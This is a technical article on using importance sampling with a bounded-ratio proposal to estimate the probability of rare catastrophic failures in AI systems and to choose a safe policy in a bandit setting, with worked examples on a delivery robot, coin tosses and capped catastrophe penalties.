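# Importance sampling from an estimated distribution with a bounded ratio as a way to learn about rare catastrophes

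## Why ordinary sampling misses rare catastrophes

Importance sampling estimates an average over one probability distribution using samples from another. Each sample has a weight that corrects for the difference between the two distributions. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces the method to work on nuclear shielding around 1950. It is most useful when the quantity of interest depends on rare events. The tester makes those events common in the sample, then gives them less weight in the estimate.

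Researchers use importance sampling to estimate how often an AI system will fail badly. A self-driving car or a language model may almost always behave well and still do something disastrous once in a million uses. Concentrating tests where disasters are estimated to be most likely can reveal them in far fewer runs than ordinary sampling. If the estimated distribution also satisfies a *ratio bound*, meaning that it gives every failure at least a fixed fraction of its true probability among failures, the number of runs needed does not depend on how rare the disasters are.

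### The price of plain testing

Let x be one case that a system may meet, such as a road layout or a user's prompt. The *deployment distribution*, p, gives each case the probability with which it will turn up in use. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails catastrophically on x and 0 if it does not. The *failure probability* is

μ = Σ p(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all cases (for continuous cases it becomes an integral). If outcomes come in degrees, f(x) can be a non-negative risk score instead, and μ is then the mean catastrophic risk.

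The obvious way to estimate μ is plain Monte Carlo, which draws n cases independently from p, runs the system on each, and reports the fraction that failed. Each test result is 1 if the system fails, which has probability μ, and 0 otherwise, so it has mean μ and variance μ(1−μ). The average of n results has mean μ and variance μ(1−μ)/n.

That variance gets smaller as μ does, which sounds like good news and isn't. An error of one in a million hardly matters when μ is 10%, and it matters a great deal when μ is itself one in a million. For small probabilities, as *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out, the useful thing to control is the ratio of the estimate to the truth. The *relative variance* does this. It is the variance of one sample's contribution divided by μ squared, which for plain Monte Carlo comes to

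μ(1−μ) / μ² = (1−μ)/μ.

The number of tests needed for a given percentage error is proportional to the relative variance. A standard error of 10% of μ requires 100 times the relative variance, or about 100/μ tests when μ is small.

Even a tester who only wants to see one failure needs about 3/μ tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. The chance that n tests all pass is (1−μ)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nμ) for small μ. This falls to 5% when nμ = ln 20 ≈ 3.

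| Failure probability μ | Relative variance | Tests for a 95% chance of one failure | Tests for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | about 3,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million | about 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion | about 3 billion | about 100 billion |

If the developer of the one-in-a-million system runs 10,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that all of them pass and the developer estimates μ at zero. In the other 1% of cases, the developer sees a failure and estimates μ at 1 in 10,000 or more, which is at least a hundred times too high. These estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that they average out to the truth over many repetitions, but no single estimate is useful. A million tests would still all pass 37% of the time. With 3 million tests, the developer can expect three failures, but the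 standard error is still 58% of μ. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 million tests, the same figure that *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial for the PyApprox software library, gives for this probability.

The 3/μ calculation can also be inverted to give an upper bound on the probability of a failure that has not yet appeared in testing. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to use the rule so that they do not mistake a run of operations without complications for proof of safety. Here, 95% confidence means that a procedure with a complication rate above 3/n would produce at least one complication in 95% or more of trials of n patients.

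The upper bound 3/n is not necessarily a good estimate of μ. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when used in later decisions. If one policy has passed 1,000 tests and another has passed a million, their bounds differ by a factor of a thousand only because one was tested more.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not deploy a car whose accident probability is above 10⁻⁸ per mile. To be reasonably confident that the probability is no higher than that, it would have to drive the car at least 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 300 million accident-free miles.

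The same researchers, at DeepMind, had this problem in simulation too, where tests are comparatively easy to run. They examined five agents controlling a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes, more than training had used, to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. They also used random testing to try to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, but 36 never fell, and the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

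### Drawing cases from another distribution

Plain sampling spends nearly all its tests on cases that the system handles. Importance sampling draws them from a *proposal* distribution, q̂, that favours the cases where failure seems likely. The hat marks it as an estimate. The tester multiplies each result by the *importance weight*

w(x) = p(x)/q̂(x)

and averages. A case that comes up twice as often under q̂ as under p therefore counts half.

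In a made-up example, a delivery robot meets four kinds of floor. It handles dry and wet floors but always falls on icy and flooded ones.

| Floor | Share in use, p | Failure, f | Share in testing, q̂ | Weight, p/q̂ | f × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Wet | 0.099 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Icy | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Flooded | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

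The true failure probability is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. Suppose ten draws from q̂ produce four icy floors, two flooded ones and four harmless ones. The robot falls in six of the ten tests, an unweighted failure rate of 60%. The weighted results add up to 4 × 0.0016 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.0084, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.00084, which is 16% below the true value. Ten ordinary tests would give an estimate of zero 99% of the time.

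The ten draws could have come out otherwise, but over many repetitions the estimate averages exactly μ. The proof takes two lines, with both sums over the cases that q̂ can produce:

E[f(x) w(x)] = Σ q̂(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q̂(x)

= Σ f(x) p(x) = μ.

The q̂ cancels. The last equality holds only if q̂(x) > 0 wherever f(x)p(x) is not zero, as Owen (2018) states in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*. The proposal must therefore give some weight to every failing case that can occur in use, but it can give no weight to safe cases. If the robot's tester leaves flooded floors out of q̂, the estimate settles at 0.0008 and misses 20% of the risk, however many tests follow.

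Apart from that condition, q̂ does not have to be accurate for the estimate to be unbiased. The tester must be able to draw a case x from q̂, run the system on it and compute p(x)/q̂(x). This ratio can be hard to compute when nobody has written p down as a formula.

### The perfect proposal

If almost any q̂ gives the right answer on average, the choice among them comes down to variance. Define the *risk distribution* q as the deployment distribution reweighted by risk and normalised:

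q(x) = p(x) f(x)/μ.

For yes-or-no failures this is just p conditioned on failure. The robot's q puts 0.8 on icy floors and 0.2 on flooded ones. The mean square of one weighted result is Σ p(x)² f(x)²/q̂(x), which equals μ² Σ q(x)²/q̂(x). Subtract the squared mean, divide by μ², and

relative variance = Σ q(x)²/q̂(x) − 1.

For the robot this is 0.64/0.5 + 0.04/0.2 − 1 = 0.48, so 48 tests give a 10% standard error. Putting p in place of q̂ gives the plain Monte Carlo value of 999, which means about 100,000 tests for the same error. Sampling from q̂ reduces the error by a constant factor, but the error still falls only with the square root of the number of tests.

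The formula is the chi-squared divergence between q and q̂, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) derives the connection in a more general setting. The formula no longer contains μ. Plain sampling needs many samples when catastrophes are rare because p is then far from q. A proposal that stays close to q avoids this problem, however small μ is.

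The best choice is then q̂ = q, which makes the relative variance zero. Every draw from q is a failing case with weight p(x)/q(x) = μ, so each test returns exactly μ and a single test would be enough. Hesterberg credits this optimum to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall.

Owen calls q "perfect, but unattainable". To write q down, the tester must know which cases fail, since q is zero everywhere else, and must divide by μ, the number they are trying to find. The tester could in principle sample from q by running plain tests and keeping the failures, but each failure takes 1/μ tests on average, which is the original problem. Even if the tester already had such samples, *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) observes that they could not compute the weights without already knowing μ.

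Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, a standard way to handle unknown constants, works badly here. With draws from q, this *self-normalised* estimate would always be 1, because every draw is a failure. The proposal has to cover safe cases too, and the best one, according to Owen's slides, draws them half the time. For a rare failure, the relative variance per draw then cannot go much below 4, so a 10% standard error takes about 400 tests.

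Hesterberg used importance sampling to estimate the 1% probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, taking 40 draws at a time from a proposal distribution centred on that threshold. The ordinary weighted estimate had a mean squared error of 0.068 squared percentage points, compared with 2.475 for plain sampling. Normalising the weights raised the error to 4.14, higher than with plain sampling. He recommends against normalising the weights when estimating small probabilities.

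The zero-variance result also assumes that the case determines the outcome, but the system or its surroundings often add randomness that the tester can neither see nor control. If f(x) is now the chance of failure on case x, and each run still ends in pass or fail, Uesato and colleagues show that the best proposal is proportional to p(x) times the square root of f(x). Even this proposal leaves some variance. Importance sampling over cases helps to the extent that failures are concentrated on particular cases. If every case fails with the same small probability, the best proposal is p, and the method gains nothing over ordinary sampling.

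### Good guesses and bad ones

In practice, then, testers have to guess at q, for instance from the failures of weaker versions of the same system. A crude guess can be enough. *Importance sampling*, a chapter of lecture notes on the University of Arizona's website, estimates the probability that a random walk starting at 0 and drifting downwards by an average of 1 per step reaches 10 before it falls to −5. A million plain simulations produced no such walk. The notes then use a walk with no drift as the proposal, chosen with no particular idea of what would work. A million of those gave an estimate of 6.74 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a stated error of about 5%, and a run of ten million gave 6.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain sampling would need about 1.5 billion walks on average to produce the event once. The notes describe the driftless proposal as far from optimal.

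A wrong guess can also make the estimate less accurate than plain sampling. Suppose the robot's tester has noticed the danger of floods but believes that the robot handles ice well. The new proposal puts 0.6999 on flooded floors and only 0.0001 on icy ones, and leaves the rest as it was. About 70% of the tests now end in a fall, so the testing looks productive, and the estimate is still unbiased. But icy floors make up four-fifths of the real risk and turn up only once in 10,000 draws on average, each with a weight of 8. The relative variance is 0.64/0.0001 + 0.04/0.6999 − 1, or about 6,400. That is more than six times the figure for plain sampling, so the same accuracy would take more than six times as many tests.

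## What a bounded ratio guarantees

The delivery robot fell in about 70% of tests under both proposals, but reaching a 10% standard error takes 48 tests under one and about 640,000 under the other. The difference comes from the ratio q(x)/q̂(x), which is a case's share of the risk divided by its share of the tests. Icy floors make up 0.8 of the risk. The better proposal gives them 0.5 of the tests, for a ratio of 1.6, while the worse one gives them 0.0001, for a ratio of 8,000.

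A ratio bound is a constant a that this ratio never exceeds:

q(x) ≤ a q̂(x) for every case x.

If a is 100, a kind of failure that makes up 10% of the risk must get at least 0.1% of the tests. The remaining tests can go anywhere.

*Online Learning 2*, a write-up of an idea of Jessica Taylor's, assumes a bound of this kind with a known a, as part of a method for choosing policies that avoid catastrophes. It calls the assumption a "grain of truth", and the phrase has an exact meaning. The bound implies that q̂ − q/a is never negative, so q̂ is a mixture:

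q̂ = (1/a) q + (1 − 1/a) h,

where h is some other distribution. Drawing from q̂ is therefore like drawing from the true risk distribution with probability 1/a and from h the rest of the time. The tester does not need to know which draws are which.

Since q and q̂ each add up to 1, a is at least 1, and equals 1 only if q̂ = q. With finitely many cases, any proposal that gives some weight to every failing case satisfies the bound for some a. The robot's worse proposal satisfies it with a = 8,000. The assumption is useful only if a is fairly small and the tester has reason to believe the bound holds.

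### From the ratio to the number of tests

Each draw contributes f(x)w(x) to the estimate. Because p(x)f(x) = μq(x),

f(x) w(x) = p(x) f(x)/q̂(x) = μ q(x)/q̂(x) ≤ aμ.

No single result can be more than *a* times the true value μ, so no average of results can be either. If *a* is 100 and the estimate is 1 in 10,000, then μ must be at least 1 in a million.

The relative variance is Σ q(x)²/q̂(x) − 1. The sum is the average of the ratio q(x)/q̂(x) over cases drawn from q, and an average cannot exceed the largest value, so

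relative variance ≤ a − 1.

Estimating the probability of failure with a relative standard error of 10% requires at most 100(a − 1) tests, whether the system fails once in a thousand uses or once in a billion.

If failures are yes-or-no, the bound also limits how many draws the tester is likely to need to see one. Let r be the probability that a draw from q̂ is a failing case. Summing q̂(x) ≥ q(x)/a over the failing cases gives r ≥ 1/a, because q sums to 1 over those cases. The chance that n draws contain no failure is at most (1 − 1/a)ⁿ. This limit falls to 5% after about 3a draws, compared with about 3/μ draws for plain sampling.

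For a system that fails once in a million uses, the figures are:

| | Plain sampling | Proposal with a = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a test ends in failure | 1 in a million | at least 1 in 100 |
| Tests for a 95% chance of one failure | about 3 million | at most 299 |
| Relative variance | 999,999 | at most 99 |
| Tests for a 10% standard error | about 100 million | at most 9,900 |
| Highest possible estimate | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

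A standard error of 10% still leaves a fair chance of an error above 10%. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on optimisation under extreme risks, gives a sample size that is enough to keep the error below a fraction ε of the truth with probability 1 − α, whatever the distribution of results. This sample size is the relative variance divided by ε²α. With a = 100, a 10% error and 95% confidence, it is 198,000 draws.

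That figure is pessimistic because it doesn't use the upper limit aμ on each result. A tester worried about safety will also care most about underestimates. A Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that the estimate from n draws is less than half of μ to at most e^(−n/(8a)). About 24a draws, or 2,400 when a is 100, bring this chance below 5%.

If the system can fail at all and the ratio bound holds with a = 100, then 299 draws from q̂ will all pass less than 5% of the time, however small μ is. A run of 299 passes can therefore rule out a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ at the 5% level, but only if the tester assumes in advance that q̂ overlaps with the failures, wherever they are. Most of the conclusion comes from that assumption, because all 299 tests would also pass if q̂ missed the failures altogether.

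Like the zero-variance result, these limits assume that the case determines the outcome. If dangerous cases end in failure only one time in ten, and the tester sees only whether each run passed, the failure rate per test can be as low as 1/(10a), and the limit on the relative variance rises from a − 1 to 10a − 1. In general, if f(x) is the chance of failure on case x, the limit is a times the average of 1/f(x) under q, minus 1. If every case fails with the same one-in-a-million probability, the tester can take q̂ = p and have a = 1, but the limit is still about a million.

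### Why limiting the weights is not enough

A similar-looking condition limits the importance weight itself. A *weight bound* is a constant B such that

p(x) ≤ B q̂(x) for every case x.

An easy way to obtain such a bound is to take half of all draws from p. Then q̂ is at least p/2 everywhere and B = 2, whatever distribution the other half comes from.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When f is at most 1, the mean square of one result is

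Σ p(x) f(x)² w(x) ≤ B Σ p(x) f(x) = Bμ,

and so

relative variance ≤ B/μ − 1.

For a failure probability of one in a million, a ratio bound of 100 limits the relative variance to 99, whereas a weight bound of 100 limits it only to about 100 million. Even the smallest possible weight bound, B = 1, gives a relative variance of 999,999, because q̂ then equals p. A weight bound can stop a bad proposal from being much worse than plain sampling, but the number of tests it guarantees to be enough still grows as failures become rarer.

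On a failing case q(x) is p(x)/μ, so the ratio bound can also be written as a condition on the weights:

p(x)/q̂(x) ≤ aμ for every failing case x.

With a = 100 and μ = 10⁻⁶, no failing case may have a weight above 1 in 10,000. Equivalently, the proposal must make every failing case at least 1/(aμ) = 10,000 times as frequent as it is in use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal proposal as one that makes every failure more frequent by the same factor, 1/μ, which here is a million. A ratio bound of a allows the increase for any failure to be up to a times smaller than this. A weight bound allows some failures to be less frequent in testing than in use.

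The ratio bound does not apply to safe cases, so their weights can be arbitrarily large, since each is multiplied by a result of zero. A tester who wants to bound both the weights and the ratio can draw half the cases from p and half from a proposal with ratio bound a. This mixture has a weight bound of 2 and a ratio bound of at most 2a.

Keeping the ratio below 100 can be hard for cases with many steps, such as a long text or a sequence of actions. Yang and colleagues point out that the weight of a whole text is a product of ratios, one for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. The ratio q/q̂ is also a product of one ratio per step. If the proposal can fall short of q by the same factor at every step, that factor must stay below about 1.047 to keep a below 100 over 100 steps, and below about 1.005 over 1,000 steps.

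### Scarce failures and uneven weights

Yang and colleagues also separate the relative variance into two costs. Write q̂_F for the proposal conditioned on failure, so that q̂ = r q̂_F on the failing cases. Then

Σ q²/q̂ = (1/r) Σ q²/q̂_F = (1 + χ²)/r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between q and q̂_F. It is zero if the proposal keeps failures in their true proportions. Subtracting 1 gives the exact formula

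relative variance = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

The term (1 − r)/r is the cost of tests that end without a failure, and χ²/r is the cost of uneven weights among the failures. For the robot:

| Proposal | Failure rate r | Scarcity, (1−r)/r | Uneven weights, χ²/r | Relative variance | Smallest valid a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.001 | 999 | 0 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Mostly ice and floods | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
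| Mostly floods | 0.7 | 0.43 | about 6,400 | about 6,400 | 8,000 |

Plain sampling has perfect coverage because it draws failures in the right proportions, but it finds very few of them. The proposal that neglects ice finds many failures but has poor coverage. Yang and colleagues warn that training a proposal to produce more failures can concentrate it on the few that are easiest to find.

The ratio bound limits both sources of variance together. It makes r at least 1/a. Since q/q̂_F equals r times q/q̂, it also makes χ² at most ra − 1, and substituting this into the formula again bounds the relative variance by a − 1. With a = 100, a proposal that produces failures in only 1% of tests must produce them in exactly the right proportions, while one that produces a failure in every test can produce some failures up to 100 times less often than q does. In either case the relative variance is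 at most 99.

### When fewer tests are enough

The constant a depends on the failure that the estimated distribution underweights most, even if that failure contributes almost nothing to the risk. Other theorems about sample size use averages of the ratio instead, and they often give smaller required sample sizes.

One such average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the mean of the logarithm of the ratio over cases drawn from q:

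KL(q‖q̂) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/q̂(x)).

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that it takes about exp(KL) draws to estimate a rare event's probability μ accurately, meaning that the estimate divided by μ is close to 1. How close the required number of draws is to exp(KL) depends on how much ln(q/q̂) varies among failures. If s is the typical size of that variation, a sample is large enough when the logarithm of the number of draws exceeds KL by several times s. If the logarithm is below KL by the same margin, the estimate will probably be too low.

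If q/q̂ is at most a, then ln(q/q̂) is at most ln a, so KL is at most ln a and exp(KL) is at most a. Under plain sampling the ratio is 1/μ on every failing case, so exp(KL) is exactly 1/μ, the familiar figure. Chatterjee and Diaconis do not try to find the best constants, and their theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the number of tests needed. For an average error of 10% under plain sampling, its upper bound is 10,000/μ tests, although 100/μ are enough.

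These numbers can be small even for a very rare event, such as getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A natural proposal is to toss a coin that comes up heads 90% of the time. The ratio is then highest at exactly 90 heads, where it is 6.8, so a = 6.8 is valid. The threshold exp(KL) is 5.2 and the relative variance is 5.1. A 10% standard error takes about 510 simulated runs of 100 tosses, compared with 6.5 × 10¹⁸ for the fair coin. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same example but print a probability near 10⁻⁴⁵ and a required sample near 10²⁸. The figures here come from summing the binomial probabilities, and the printed ones appear to come from a sign error.

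*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) reaches the same threshold for rare events by a different argument. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* replaces the threshold with an exact condition for a sequence of problems, each with its own μ, q̂ and number of draws n. The estimate divided by μ converges to 1 if and only if the ratio q/q̂ at a failure drawn at random from q, divided by n, converges to zero in probability. Failures with very large ratios don't prevent this if their share of the risk goes to zero. If the ratio is at most a, the condition holds whenever n grows faster than a.

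The same paper proves that the failure rate r is at least exp(−KL). This is a version of r ≥ 1/a that doesn't require a limit on the worst-case ratio. In the coin example, this lower bound is 19%, and the actual failure rate is 58%.

Let χ² now stand for the divergence between q and the whole proposal q̂, in other words the relative variance. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses the inequality KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²). Since χ² is at most a − 1, this puts the three measures in order:

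exp(KL) ≤ 1 + χ² ≤ a.

The values of exp(KL), 1 + χ² and a can be very far apart. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the target is 100 tosses of a coin with a 70% chance of heads, and the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin. Here exp(KL) is about 3,700, 1 + χ² is about 2.8 million, and a is about 4 × 10¹⁴, the ratio for 100 heads in a row. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, so adding one standard deviation as a safety margin multiplies the 3,700 by nearly 50. The result is still far fewer draws than a variance-based estimate would give, because a few outcomes with huge weights dominate the variance and most samples are reasonably accurate without them. Sanz-Alonso notes that the mean squared error can even be infinite when the method almost always gives small errors, so he treats a small mean squared error as sufficient for success but not necessary.

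A tester may also want to know what the failures are like, for instance what share of the robot's falls happen on ice. The tester can estimate this share by dividing the total weight of the falls on ice by the total weight of all falls. Safe cases do not enter the division, so this avoids the trouble that normalising causes when estimating μ. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that, for any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of a normalised estimate of this form after n draws is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n. Under a ratio bound, the error is therefore at most 4a/n. With a = 100, 40,000 draws are enough to estimate the share of any kind of failure with a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points.

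They also prove a converse for families of problems in which χ² grows without limit, provided that the ratio does not vary too much under the target. If n grows like 1 + χ² raised to a power slightly above 1, the error vanishes for every bounded quantity, but if the power is slightly below 1, the error persists for some bounded quantity. Practitioners often express the same idea as an *effective sample size* of about n/(1 + χ²). By that measure, 10,000 draws with a = 100 are worth at least about 100 draws from q.

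### Ever rarer events

Researchers in rare-event simulation usually judge a method by how the number of tests it needs changes across a family of problems in which μ tends to zero. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, defines the two usual standards. One is *bounded relative error*, which means that the relative variance stays below some fixed number throughout the family. A fixed number of tests then gives at least a fixed percentage accuracy, however rare the event becomes. A ratio bound guarantees bounded relative error if the same a holds for every problem in the family.

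*Logarithmic efficiency* is a weaker standard. Let M be the mean square of one weighted result, which can never be less than μ². The method is logarithmically efficient if

ln M / ln μ² → 1 as μ → 0.

For plain sampling, M = μ, so this ratio is always 1/2. Under logarithmic efficiency, the number of tests can grow without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of 1/μ. The ratio bound a can therefore grow as failures become rarer, as long as ln a grows more slowly than ln(1/μ).

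The biased coin is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. Raising the number of tosses from 100 to 10,000 lowers the probability of at least 90% heads from about 10⁻¹⁷ to about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. The relative variance rises from 5 to about 59, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. A 10% standard error then takes about 5,900 runs instead of 510, so the biased coin is still an excellent proposal for practical purposes.

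Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, find the same kind of growth in a standard method for systems driven by random noise, which shifts the centre of the proposal to the most likely failure. In their two-variable example, reducing the noise strength from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the failure probability from 3.7 × 10⁻²² to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. But the number of tests needed should only about triple, because the standard deviation relative to the mean grows as the noise strength to the power −1/4. They also construct a proposal that follows the shape of the failure region's boundary near the most likely failure, and its relative error shrinks as failures become rarer. Their proofs require a smooth boundary and a single most likely failure, and the variance result covers only a neighbourhood of that failure.

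L'Ecuyer and colleagues argue that even bounded relative error can be too weak in practice. A tester usually has to estimate the variance from the same draws as the mean, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the fourth power of the results. A ratio bound controls every power. For any k ≥ 1, the mean of (f(x)w(x)/μ)ᵏ is

Σ q(x) (q(x)/q̂(x))ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ aᵏ⁻¹.

Without such a bound, the variance can be tiny while the means of higher powers grow without limit. In one of their examples, a machine has two components of each of two types and breaks down when both components of one type have failed. A parameter ε sets how rare breakdowns are. At ε = 0.1, the machine has about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down before it returns to full working order. Almost all breakdowns begin with a component of the first type. The direct route that starts with the second type accounts for one breakdown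 in 100 million, but their proposal produces it only about once in a trillion draws, so a must be at least 10,000. The relative variance is still only about 0.01. As ε tends to zero, so does the relative variance, but the mean fourth power grows without limit. Drawing this route about once in 100 million draws, in line with its true share, prevents that growth.

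## Choosing a policy with capped catastrophe penalties

With a ratio bound of 100, a tester can estimate any failure probability to within a standard error of 10% in at most 9,900 tests. A developer choosing one of several policies to deploy does not need such a precise estimate for every one. If a policy is far too dangerous to use, it does not matter whether it fails once in a hundred uses or once in a thousand. Jessica Taylor's method, which Ryan Carey wrote up in *Online Learning 2*, therefore limits the penalty that a single test can impose. The ratio bound ensures that this limit distorts the average payoff only of policies that are already too risky to choose.

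### Christiano's model of catastrophes

The method grew out of a model of learning that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in May 2016. In this model, a catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. An agent earns a reward in each of a series of episodes. During training it can also consult an oracle that judges whether the record of an episode is catastrophic. The record can come from an invented situation, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Christiano assumes that some policies never cause a catastrophe, whatever happens in the environment, and he wants the agent to earn about as much as the best of these policies.

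If the agent can consult the oracle without limit, a simple procedure works. Before each real episode, the trainer searches all possible environments for one in which the agent would act catastrophically, adds that episode to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until no such environments remain. But the number of environments is exponentially large, so Christiano suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second learner rewarded for leading the agent into catastrophes. The agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. This form of *adversarial training* relies on the hope that if the adversary cannot find a catastrophe, none will occur in real episodes.

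Christiano came closer to the ratio bound in Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, where he posed a question about human feedback. A predictor answers 100,000 questions a day, a human can check only one of them, and a single bad answer makes the whole day a failure. Christiano assumes that the predictor is nearly as good as some algorithm whose answers are always acceptable. Over any sequence of data, the predictor's total log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens, is at most 10 bits higher than that algorithm's. It therefore gives every sequence at least 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the probability that the good algorithm gives it. The 1,024 corresponds to the constant a, and *Online Learning 2* acknowledges the similarity.

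Checking a random question each day could allow a million bad days. Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days in the worst case, but he would have welcomed any guarantee that did not depend on the number of questions. His shorter post *Active learning for opaque predictors* explains the underlying concern that a system may keep making bad predictions about rare situations because nobody corrects them.

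He considered having the predictor generate questions that it would answer badly. But some questions are hard for any predictor, so a bad answer does not show that more training would help. The learner in Taylor's model does not have this problem because it directly observes how risky each policy is on each case it tries.

### The bandit problem

Taylor's model is a *bandit problem*, in which a learner must choose among several options, or *arms*, whose average payoffs it can discover only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines. Here each of K arms is a policy. On a case x, arm i earns a reward R(x,i) between 0 and b and carries a catastrophic risk C(x,i) between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

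M(x,i) = R(x,i) − C(x,i)/τ.

The *risk tolerance* τ is the catastrophe probability whose expected penalty equals one unit of reward. If τ is 10⁻⁶, a catastrophe that is certain to happen carries a penalty of a million units. The learner aims to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm whose mean payoff under p is within ε of the best.

The learner first has a test phase in which catastrophes do no harm, either because they happen in a simulator or because human overseers only assess what the policy would have done. It then commits to one arm for deployment. It knows p, and for each arm it has a proposal q̂ᵢ, which is a guess at that arm's risk distribution qᵢ. Every proposal satisfies the ratio bound with the same known a. At least one arm carries no risk on any case.

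The obvious method is to draw cases from p and compare the arms' average payoffs. *Online Learning 2* does this with Median Elimination, an algorithm that Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) describe for payoffs between 0 and 1 in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. The learner samples every arm equally often, discards the half with the lower averages, and repeats this with the rest until one arm remains.

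In the first round, the learner allows a loss of ε/4 and an error probability of δ/2. In each later round, it multiplies the allowed loss by 3/4 and the error probability by 1/2. A round may discard the best arm, but it will probably keep another that is nearly as good. Over all rounds, the losses add up to at most ε and the error probabilities to at most δ. Each new round needs about 16/9 as many samples per arm because the allowed loss is smaller, but only half as many arms remain, so the round uses about 8/9 as many samples as the one before. The total number of samples is therefore proportional to K ln(1/δ)/ε².

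If payoffs are spread over a range of width W, the learner can divide them by W to fit them between 0 and 1. It must then distinguish differences of ε/W instead of ε, which takes W² times as many samples. The raw payoff runs from −1/τ to b, so the number of steps is proportional to

K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε².

For b = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the squared range is about 10¹².

### Capping the penalty

At each step, Taylor's learner tries an arm on two cases. It draws x from p to measure the reward and x′ from q̂ᵢ to measure the risk. It then records the payoff

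Sᵢ = R(x,i) − min( (ε+b)a, p(x′)C(x′,i)/(q̂ᵢ(x′)τ) ).

The first quantity in the brackets is the cap, and the second is the usual importance-weighted penalty, which is correct on average. The recorded payoff always lies between −(ε+b)a and b, so its range no longer depends on τ.

Capping penalties makes dangerous arms look better than they are, but Taylor's theorem shows that this cannot mislead the learner. If an arm's mean capped payoff is less than ε below the highest, the cap has not changed that arm's mean, and its true mean payoff is also within ε of the best.

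To prove this, write μᵢ for the mean catastrophic risk of arm i under p and Lᵢ = μᵢ/τ for its mean penalty. Since p(x′)C(x′,i) = μᵢqᵢ(x′), the weighted penalty on a case x′ is

Lᵢ qᵢ(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′),

and by the ratio bound this is at most aLᵢ.

Suppose first that Lᵢ is at most b + ε. Then no weighted penalty is above (b + ε)a, so the cap never takes effect and the arm's mean capped payoff equals its mean true payoff.

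Now suppose that Lᵢ is greater than b + ε. The mean capped penalty is

Σ q̂ᵢ(x′) min( (ε+b)a, Lᵢ qᵢ(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′) )

= Σ min( (ε+b)a q̂ᵢ(x′), Lᵢ qᵢ(x′) ).

Since a·q̂ᵢ(x′) ≥ qᵢ(x′), both quantities in the last bracket are at least (b+ε)qᵢ(x′). The qᵢ(x′) add up to 1, so the mean capped penalty is at least b + ε. The reward is at most b, so the mean capped payoff is at most −ε. The risk-free arm has a mean capped payoff of at least 0, so arm i is at least ε worse than the best arm, and the theorem does not apply to it.

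Every arm that is less than ε behind therefore has the same mean with and without the cap. Capping can only raise an arm's mean, so the highest capped mean is at least as high as the highest true mean. An arm within ε of the highest capped mean is therefore also within ε of the highest true mean, which completes the proof.

Take b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ = 10⁻⁶ and a = 100, which puts the cap at 110. Suppose that the delivery robot has four speed settings:

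| Speed | Mean reward | Failure probability | Mean true payoff | Mean capped payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 1 in 10 million | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fast | 0.9 | 2 in a million | −1.1 | between −1.1 and −0.2 |
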